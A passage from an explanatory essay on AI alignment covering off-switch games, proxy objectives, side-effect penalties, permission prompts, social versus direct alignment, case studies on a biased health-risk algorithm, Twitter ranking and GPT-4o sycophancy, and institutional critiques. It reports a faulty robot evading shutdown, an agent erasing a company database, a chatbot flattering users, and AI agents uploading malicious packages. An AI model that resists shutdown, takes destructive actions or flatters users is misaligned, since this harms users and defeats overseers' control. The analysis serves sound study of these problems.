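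In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a single wrong sign can have the same effect. (CIRL is another name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus to a plus. The faulty robot then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about θ. If θ is 1, the action loses 50, and the robot ignores an order to shut down because it expects a large gain.

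This combination occurs 5% of the time and subtracts 2.5 from the average result, while the best possible result in any other case is 2. The game is therefore not worth playing, even with an off switch. If the designers program the robot to shut down whenever someone orders it to, the average result rises to 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can find a way to, and the average result is then a loss again.

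The off-switch theorems still hold, but they assume that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model. Carey points out that people most need a shutdown button when part of that model is wrong. He argues for systems that shut down as long as one small, verified component works. This seems right for any machine that could do serious damage. Uncertainty can still give the machine a reason to ask in ordinary cases, where its model is good enough.

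Even with a correct model, the guarantee depends on the person and on what the machine knows. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game will shut down when asked if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what the person has observed. When a worker tells a robot to stop because she has seen a child behind it, the robot could misread her order if it doesn't know she has seen anything.

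Serving several people adds another difficulty. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note that people with different interests may strategically mislead a robot that is learning from them. For example, a resident who mildly prefers a gym might act as if she were desperate for one. The researchers studied whether people would be less likely to do this if they had to live with the poor choices they made while demonstrating a false preference.

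### Revising the objective as the work proceeds

A person who can't write a complete objective at the start may still be able to correct it later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a robot that eventually makes a person worse off by optimising a fixed proxy. They also consider a version in which the person can replace the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals.

In the recommender example, the system optimised revenue and engagement quality until it reached (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility had fallen from 20 to 16. Suppose the designers then change the proxy to diversity plus well-being. At that point, a little extra capacity adds the most utility when it goes to these two attributes, so utility rises towards 20 as the system moves capacity back to them. The designers have to step in again at (5, 5, 5, 5), or utility will start to fall again.

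Theorem 3 in their paper guarantees an improvement close to the current state if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity there. By repeating this step, the person can keep gaining until the attributes in the proxy are no more sensitive than the next one on the list. The result depends on several assumptions besides smooth functions and diminishing returns:

- The robot is efficient. It lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps it raise one in the proxy.
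- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.
- The person knows which attributes are most sensitive at the moment.
- The robot doesn't interfere with the updates.

Without the first assumption, a recommender could destroy diversity for almost no extra revenue. The best guaranteed gain would then be zero, which the person would get by switching the robot off immediately.

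The third assumption may hold even though the designers left well-being out of the proxy because it was so hard to measure. They may be able to tell that well-being is running low without measuring it precisely, just as a shopkeeper can see that a shelf is nearly empty without counting the tins. The second assumption is more of a problem for software agents. The agent that erased PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, which left no time for an update.

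Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine proxy updates with a robot that does not change any attribute the proxy omits. If each new proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, the process leads to the best possible state. Building a robot that leaves omitted attributes alone is the problem that impact penalties were meant to solve.

### Clues in the state of the world

People also reveal some of their preferences by how they leave their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that enters a room where Alice has been walking around for some time. The vase in the middle is intact, so she has probably been avoiding it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains the same idea with a spotless carpet beside a paved path. If nobody has walked on the carpet, the robot probably shouldn't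 either.

Suppose the robot initially assigns a 50% probability to Alice caring about the vase. The vase has a 95% chance of surviving a month of her walking around if she cares about it, and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If the robot then sees the vase intact, its estimate that she cares rises to about 83%. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that does this for many possible rewards. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the past actions that could have led to the present state, then looks for the reward that makes this state most likely.

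In tests in small gridworlds, the algorithm, relative reachability and a simpler penalty for change all saved a vase on the robot's route. The algorithm did better when the robot had to keep a toy train running by putting in a new battery. One battery was already missing and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. When the task reward didn't include the train, both penalties discouraged the robot from using up another battery, and the train stopped. Inferring what Alice wants addresses a weakness of impact penalties, which don't distinguish wanted changes from unwanted ones.

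The algorithm failed when Alice had no reason to go near the vase. The robot could then learn nothing about her wishes from the intact vase, and broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase.

The method requires a model of how the world works to distinguish what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. Someone also has to list the relevant features by hand. Shah and colleagues mention a deeper limit, which is that people want the air to contain oxygen but didn't put it there, so a robot looking for signs of human effort wouldn't learn that they value it. The robot can also mistake neglect for preference, since a building may lack a ramp because the people who need one had no say.

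### Learning penalties from feedback

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a method for learning about side effects after a system is in use. In its example, a self-driving car splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. The car learns to avoid this only after someone gives it feedback, which it turns into a penalty for similar actions.

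The car still puts its original task first, but it may do that task less well, up to a limit called slack. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the slack is 10%, the car may spend up to two extra minutes avoiding splashes. Within that limit, it reduces the learned penalty as much as possible. The user only has to say how much delay is acceptable, instead of finding a single weight for the penalty.

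Saisubramanian and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it puts the task first. A car, for example, shouldn't hit someone to save three minutes. The method also learns from side effects that have already happened, which is acceptable for wet trousers but not for a deleted database. Feedback can be expensive, late or biased, and having to supervise the machine constantly may overload the user.

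### Ratings, written principles and permission prompts

Reward models trained on human ratings are also objectives learned from people. Unlike Alice's cautious robot, a language model trained to raise a single score has no incentive to avoid answers that differ from anything the raters saw. Gao and colleagues think most of the damage from over-optimisation occurs in such answers.

Collecting new ratings during training is similar to updating the proxy at intervals. In the 2026 experiment, the language model over-optimised each updated proxy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, it moved too fast for how often the proxy was updated. Ratings still teach models to be helpful, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

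Developers also write down principles for their models, as in Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. A written principle can cover situations that no rater has seen, such as another program using memory that an agent needs. But written principles are incomplete, like contracts, and a model that can state a principle can still give it too little weight.

The evidence on how much written rules reduce side effects is mixed and mostly indirect. Asking agents not to disturb existing work helped only a little in ClashBench, while stating the limits helped far more in the paired scenarios of OverEager-Bench. But those rules were part of the request, and training a model on a long document of principles could have a larger or smaller effect. Claude models had the lowest rate of damage in ClashBench and the highest in VeriHarm-Bench. Neither benchmark compared a model trained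 on such principles with the same model trained without them.

Permission prompts apply the off-switch game to everyday work by having the agent propose a command and wait for approval. The benefit of asking is not yet settled, because OverEager-Bench and SNARE gave conflicting results for the product that asks before continuing.

Each question also takes up someone's time. If deleting the folder in the earlier example by mistake counts as a loss of 15, and interrupting a reliable person counts as a loss of 0.5, the agent should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above one in thirty. Asking about every command would often lose more than it saved. If an agent made 200 requests a day and each took 15 seconds to check, the user would spend 50 minutes a day on them.

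Many users would probably start approving requests without reading them. In the off-switch game, such a user lets the agent go ahead whatever U is, so asking only delays the action. The prompt would then offer no protection, although the company could still point to a record that a person had approved every command.

An agent can ask less often if it first looks for a plan that needs no permission. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe such a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh. The agent starts by assuming that it may not change any feature it is unsure about. If it can still do its task, it goes ahead without asking. Otherwise, it chooses a few of these features and asks whether it may change them. For example, a coding agent could use free memory when there is some, and ask only when it would have to stop another program. An agent using this method would still never ask about something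 missing from its list of features, such as the fish pond that shares a tank with the greenhouse.

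## When the operator gets what it wants and other people bear the cost

The methods for learning a goal all start with a person whose wishes the system should learn, such as the engineer who wrote the reward or the user who answers a permission prompt. The person who gets hurt is often someone else. A system could learn its operator's wishes perfectly, ask before every step, and still harm a neighbour whom the operator doesn't care about.

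Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, therefore distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that creates and controls it. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two come apart because of externalities, the uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them. (These can also be benefits, as when a research tool helps many people besides its developer.)

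The firm using the office robot wanted the vase intact, so it had a reason to fix the robot. If the vase had belonged to a tenant next door, the firm might have been satisfied with the robot as it was.

### A system that serves its operator perfectly

Suppose a delivery firm uses an AI system to plan its routes, and its lorries can save time by driving down a residential street. The first lorry to take this shortcut saves the firm £50 a day, the second £40, the third £30, the fourth £20 and the fifth £10. Each lorry costs the residents £35 a day in noise, fumes and danger.

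| Lorries using the street | Firm's gain | Residents' loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 2 | £90 | £70 | £20 |
| 5 | £150 | £175 | −£25 |

The firm asked for the cheapest routes, so the system sends all five lorries down the street. The firm gets what it wants, but the firm and residents together are £25 worse off than if no lorry had used the street. A clarifying question wouldn't help, because the firm would answer that it wants the £150.

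The total is highest with two lorries rather than none. Korinek and Balwit make the same point about AI systems that displace some jobs but create a lot of value. Society should weigh the harm properly, which may not mean eliminating it.

The council could make the firm weigh the harm by charging it £35 for each lorry. The firm would then send two, since the third saves only £30. If the council passed the £70 on to the residents, they would be no worse off and the firm would still be £20 ahead. Korinek and Balwit discuss taxes of this kind alongside bans, minimum standards, rights to sue, and informal pressure from employees and customers. A tax works only if someone can measure the harm, and few harms from AI are as easy to price as this one.

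Adding up the money also assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone. A rule based only on the worst-off party would allow no lorries unless the residents received compensation. Because people disagree about such rules, Korinek and Balwit don't require a complete ranking of outcomes. In their formal definition, a system violates social alignment when it makes a choice that society generally agrees is wrong. An AI that wins customers from its company's rival therefore doesn't violate social alignment, even though the rival loses money, because society accepts lawful competition.

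This definition is practical, but it can exclude new kinds of harm because people haven't yet had time to agree on them. For example, legal limits on mass surveillance would have been redundant when watching people took a lot of labour. AI has made surveillance cheap, and Korinek and Balwit argue that society now needs new limits.

They also use one imaginary system to illustrate both kinds of failure. Mark builds a recommender that maximises engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In one version, Mark is dismayed because the goal he set was too narrow for his own purposes, which is a failure of direct alignment. In the other, he finds out and doesn't change course, which is a failure of social alignment. The software and the harm are the same in both, so to tell which kind of failure has occurred in a real company, we would have to know what the operator knew and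 wanted.

### Health care: predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools, which news reports identified as a product of the company Optum.

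The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the cost of their care the following year. Its manufacturer chose cost as the target, as was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Cost leaves out untreated illness, so it is an imperfect proxy for need, even though sicker people usually receive more care.

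Obermeyer and colleagues analysed the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

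The tool did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so a check of predicted costs against actual costs would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. Because the tool predicted cost accurately, its score reproduced this gap in treatment, and hospitals used that score as a measure of need.

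To see how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three tools of their own on the hospital's data, changing only what each tool predicted. The table shows the patients each tool placed at or above the 97th percentile. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the tool predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
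|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The first two rows suggest that the original tool didn't serve even a hospital that only wanted to save money. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on things such as primary care. Such a hospital would have done better to predict avoidable cost, which would also have raised the Black share of the top group by about half. Much of the harm therefore came from a poor proxy, and a better one could have benefited both the hospital and its patients. Their interests conflict only in the choice between the second and third rows, because the third finds more illness but less avoidable cost.

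Doctors could have corrected the scores, because the hospital asked them to consider everyone above the 55th percentile, but their decisions changed the result very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

These figures measure who was in line for help but don't measure what happened to those who missed out. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure, both of which other research links to earlier death. The study did not estimate how many deaths or emergencies the programme would have prevented.

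#### After the study

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own set of 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index combining health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was a trial, and they planned to put a better predictor into a later version of the product.

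The researchers also offered other organisations free help to remove bias from their algorithms, according to *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. Eight of the top health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

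The case has since become a standard test for research on biased targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing possible targets and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one in this case. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study how the information fed into a tool matters, as well as what the tool predicts.

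A developer can check a model for bias and still miss this kind. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a model for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. For each racial group, its developers compared predicted with actual costs and checked how accurately the model predicted hospital and emergency visits. The tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed the cost comparison. Neither costs nor visits include care that a patient needed but never received.

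### Social media: ranking by engagement

Unlike the patients, who had no say in the tool that scored them, people choose to use a social network. It is therefore harder to tell whether its ranking system harms them or gives them what they want.

Many platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of response, including whether the user would reply, share the tweet or stay on it for at least two minutes. This worked by the company's own measure: in its randomised tests, people spent more time on Twitter with the ranked feed than with one that showed the newest tweets first. But predicted engagement, like the proxy in the four-attribute recommender example, leaves out things that matter to people, such as whether readers are glad to have seen a tweet and how it affects their opinion of others.

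Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets shows what the algorithm's ranking adds to people's own choices about whom to follow.

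The results are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47), were more partisan (0.24) and were more hostile to political opponents (0.24). They left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Readers also felt angrier (0.27) and happier (0.12). The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed contented users are more likely to return.

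When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked feed very slightly higher overall than the chronological feed (by 0.06), but they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). For politics, at least, the ranking got Twitter more of its users' time without showing them more of what they said they wanted.

#### Ranking by what people say they want

An obvious remedy is to rank posts by people's stated preferences. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by whether that person had said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed.

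However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Readers saw about as much hostility towards their opponents as before. The new feed also made no significant difference to how people felt about either side, compared with the engagement feed. An externality therefore remained, because better alignment with the reader did little for the people the reader dislikes.

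The researchers also tested a version that used hostility to break ties between tweets the reader had rated equally. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. This is promising, but each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. A platform could choose from a far larger pool, which might include civil tweets from the other side that readers would be glad to see.

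Milli and colleagues discuss a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues that had different results. It defined groups by race or religion instead of politics, and found that ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. People may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse, which would explain why asking them what they want doesn't remove the political bias.

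#### Evidence against lasting harm

In 2023, Guess and colleagues reported experiments on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms. They found no significant effect on people's dislike of the other political side, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiments began. Research has also found that users often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which weakens the popular idea that YouTube's recommendations draw people into extremism.

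The null result doesn't contradict the Twitter audit, which recorded how people said they felt right after reading each tweet. A small reaction may fade within minutes or make no difference alongside everything else a person hears about politics. The audit is therefore good evidence of what the algorithm selects but weak evidence of lasting changes in users. Those momentary feelings also can't show whether someone's wellbeing changed over months. The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

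Neither study could measure how ranking changes what people write. If users learn that angry posts get more attention, they may write more of them, and those posts will appear in the chronological feed too. The two feeds could then look similar even though the algorithm had led to more angry posts in both.

Twitter users who disliked the ranked feed could switch to the chronological one, but that option does not protect anyone whom other users learn to despise from their feeds. According to Milli and colleagues, platforms seldom learn users' stated preferences, and engagement was still the main target for ranking when they wrote.

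### Chatbots: rewarding answers that people like

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

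OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's Model Spec, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

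In an invented example of how this could happen, a user writes that he has argued with his manager and will resign tonight. One answer suggests waiting until morning and scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user feedback. Another encourages him to resign and scores 5 and 9. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and feedback 20%, the first answer scores higher overall, 7.2 to 5.8. If they have equal weight, the second scores higher, 7 to 6. The higher-scoring answer changes when the weight on feedback passes 37.5%, although neither signal has become less accurate.

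#### Why the tests missed it

The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's only reason to hold the update back was that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

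The user trial had a weakness similar to the one in the health care cost comparison. Training had rewarded answers that users liked, and the trial then checked whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to flatter people would likely pass. The testers could notice the problem because they judged the model against a broader idea of good behaviour.

People also rate answers within seconds, but may not discover the harm from bad advice for weeks. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The user who resigned might have given the encouraging answer a thumbs-up, then regretted his decision the next day. His family, who never saw the conversation, might regret it too.

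It is unclear how many people the update harmed. OpenAI named several dangers, including effects on mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but did not say in its account how many users suffered them. The company judged the problem by watching early use and reading feedback over a weekend. That was enough to justify withdrawing the model, but not to show much about how users fared afterwards.

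OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday and on the Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to offer some users early versions for comment. These changes address the mistake directly by adding evidence other than immediate approval, but the company still decides how much that evidence should count when users say they like a model.

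### What the operators knew

In the health-care case, the manufacturer probably did not foresee the harm. It followed standard industry practice and left race out of the inputs, and when researchers showed it the problem, it confirmed their results and worked with them on a solution. But it could have foreseen the harm, because, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Since their study was published in 2019, a company that sells a cost-only score as a measure of need has had much less excuse.

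OpenAI had more warning. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, though that research wasn't yet part of its release process. It had also worked with the MIT Media Lab on a randomised trial, one of several studies of chatbots and emotional wellbeing that the forum post links to. Even so, OpenAI seems to have underestimated a warning rather than knowingly accepted a harm, and it acted within days once the problem was clear. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company has an interest in describing its mistakes as honest ones, but the account does include the embarrassing detail that OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts.

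Twitter knew that ranking by engagement kept people on the platform for longer. The audit shows what the algorithm selected, but not whether the people running it had measured hostility or how they weighed it. The accusation was familiar, since a survey of American adults had found that people thought social media amplified hostile content and shouldn't. But an operator could point to the null results on Facebook and Instagram and sincerely doubt that its feed did lasting damage.

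None of these is as clear a case of knowingly continuing to cause harm as the second version of the imaginary Mark example. An operator can avoid becoming a clear case by not looking for the harm it causes. Korinek and Balwit note that operators may be unaware of this harm and may have too little incentive to find out. They suggest AI impact assessments, modelled on the environmental assessments that governments require before someone builds a highway or a pipeline.

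An assessment could be enough for an operator that wants to fix the problem, as the health-care manufacturer apparently did. It wouldn't be enough for the delivery firm, which may know exactly what its lorries cost the residents and still prefer the £150. But the assessment would record that cost, which a council would need before setting a charge.

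## The argument that the danger lies in human institutions

Some critics of the alignment argument think that most harm from AI is caused by the companies, markets and states that use it, and can be reduced by changing how they behave. For example, a council could get a delivery firm to send fewer lorries down a street by charging for each one, without any change to the firm's routing software.

People who locate the danger in human institutions make four claims that often appear together. The first is that machines have no purposes except the ones people give them. The second is that the runaway optimiser of the thought experiments is really a picture of the corporation. The third is that talk about future machines draws attention away from present harms and the firms responsible for them. The fourth is that the risk depends on how people deploy AI, and that institutions can slow and contain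 its deployment. None of these claims follows from the others. Someone could trust regulators to contain AI, for example, and still think that a machine can go wrong in ways its makers never intended.

### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Arthur Samuel published a rebuttal to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under rules the programmer wrote. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

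Samuel was well placed to make this argument because Wiener had used learning programs like his as evidence that machines can exceed their makers' understanding. Samuel argued that a program that beats its author at checkers is still carrying out a learning procedure the author wrote. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

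Wiener's warning doesn't depend on machines rebelling, though this argument is a good answer to anyone who fears they will. The office robot breaks the vase without having a will. In Samuel's terms, its designers intended it to deliver the box quickly, and going through the vase is a subsidiary intention that follows from that. The vase broke because the designers left something out of the robot's specification, even though everything the robot did followed from it. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* also argues that, in current systems, the deeper issue is specification and not consciousness.

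Programmers also may not know what will follow from the rules they write. A programmer who writes a correct program to find the prime factors of a 60-digit number has, in Samuel's sense, put the answer in, but still has to run the program to learn what it is. Developers of neural networks know even less in advance, because they write a training procedure and then have to find out what the network has learned, as the key-collecting agent showed.

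Wiener himself blamed people more than machines. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that computers could get the upper hand, but that the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness" in people who don't understand what machines can and can't do. He and Samuel therefore agreed that people are responsible for what machines do, but disagreed about whether this means people are in control.

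A more recent version of Samuel's view avoids this problem. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (November 2026) finds little evidence that the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous, let alone self-aware.

### The corporation as a runaway optimiser

In December 2017, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay on BuzzFeed about Silicon Valley. According to extracts in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he began with Elon Musk's thought experiment in which a strawberry-picking AI destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI did what every technology start-up wishes it could do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

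Chiang used to find it odd that an AI clever enough to do this could not ask whether it was a good idea, as most adults can. Then he realised that corporations already act without asking that question. The people who run them are presumably capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and pushes them to let the market decide what is good. He concluded that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017). He was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

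Chiang's 2023 essay for the *New Yorker*, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", makes a stronger argument. He compares AI to a firm of management consultants, which helps executives cut jobs and gives them someone else to blame. He then imagines an AI that obeys people completely and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. It could still do as much harm as the consultants, because the instructions themselves can be harmful. An AI can therefore be directly aligned without being socially aligned, and solving the technical problem would not change that.

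Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) called the economics in the 2017 essay "an incoherent mess that went nowhere". One difficulty is that companies have to sell what they make. A strawberry company would run out of buyers long before it ran out of land, so its growth is more limited than that of an AI that aims only to grow more strawberries. But markets don't provide such a limit when the harm falls on outsiders, and those are the cases that concern Chiang.

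His explanation of why technologists fear AI may be right about some of them, but it doesn't bear on whether the fear is justified. It also fits the history badly. Wiener was a mathematics professor and had no start-up to project onto a machine, yet one of his examples was a factory that ruined its owner by maximising output.

The comparison may even help the argument that Chiang wanted to undermine. If a corporation poisons a river because its objective is profit and the river doesn't appear in its accounts, it has harmed something people care about by pursuing an incomplete objective hard. It has done so even though it is full of people who know that rivers matter. Anyone who accepts this description of companies accepts that the pattern is real. The example also weakens Pinker's claim that an intelligent system would be too sensible to behave this way.

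*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from an AI system, uses the same reasoning on a larger scale. It collects cases from many fields in which a similar pattern has already caused serious harm, to show that worries about superintelligence are based on recurring failures. These cases show that the failure is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely a particular machine is to fail, because anyone who looks for precedents will find the optimisers that did damage more easily than the ones that did none.

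Companies and AI agents also differ in what can stop them. A company acts through employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and it usually acts slowly enough for a court to intervene. The agent that erased PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds, without needing anyone's cooperation. But it is easier to retrain or switch off a program than to reform a large company. Stricter control of corporations would reduce the harm they choose to do with AI, but engineers would still have to work out how to build an agent that leaves other people's files alone.

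### Present harms and the firms responsible

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied three days later in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. The four had earlier written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models.

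They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but objected that it dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and ignored harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that language that makes AI systems sound like people misplaces the blame, because accountability belongs "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted the law to make companies document their training data and model designs and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and those who filter disturbing outputs for a living, to have a say.

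A 2017 post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, reported that AI researchers who talked about "value-aligned AI" usually meant AI that followed its user's preferences. Whose preferences a system includes, and whose it hides, is a political choice, as disputes over biased software in criminal sentencing, housing and hiring had already shown. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October 2026, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its products as almost beyond human understanding. It quotes Bender's complaint about whom news outlets treat as experts.

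DAIR's statement makes a moral claim and an empirical one. The moral claim is that companies should answer for the harm they do now, which seems right even if future systems are also dangerous. The empirical claim is that talk of future dangers distracts people from present ones, and researchers have tested a version of this claim.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

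This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, which assumes that the public's capacity for worry is fixed. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislative committee has limited time and a foundation that pays for research on superintelligence can't spend the same money on wage theft. Reading a few headlines in a survey also can't reproduce the effect of months of news coverage. In the United States, state legislatures introduced 700 bills related to AI in 2024, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, so legislators had not lost interest in regulating AI. But it is unclear from that count which harms the bills addressed, or what legislators would have done without the warnings.

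It has also become harder to separate present harms from future ones. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (September 2026) lists break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In one case, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of shared code, and tried to steal login details there. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been on the site but called their actions "benign". These incidents fit DAIR's focus on harms with real victims and companies that can be held to account. They also fit the other camp's warnings, because the companies say they didn't ask for what the machines did.

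### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case for relying on institutions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a July 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan said he expects a transformation on that scale, but over decades, because so much has to go right before a more capable model changes the economy.

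The essay shifts the question from intelligence to power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. There are then two ways to stop a very capable system from doing great harm. One can try to make sure that it wants the right things, or one can stop it from acquiring much power in the first place. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on limiting its power. They would borrow methods that engineers already use:

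- giving a system access only to what its task requires, a rule known as least privilege
- making its actions reversible
- auditing it before and during use
- installing circuit breakers, which halt it when it crosses a safety threshold

Proponents of this argument don't want a person to approve every action, because they think that person would either approve actions without checking them or make the system too slow to compete.

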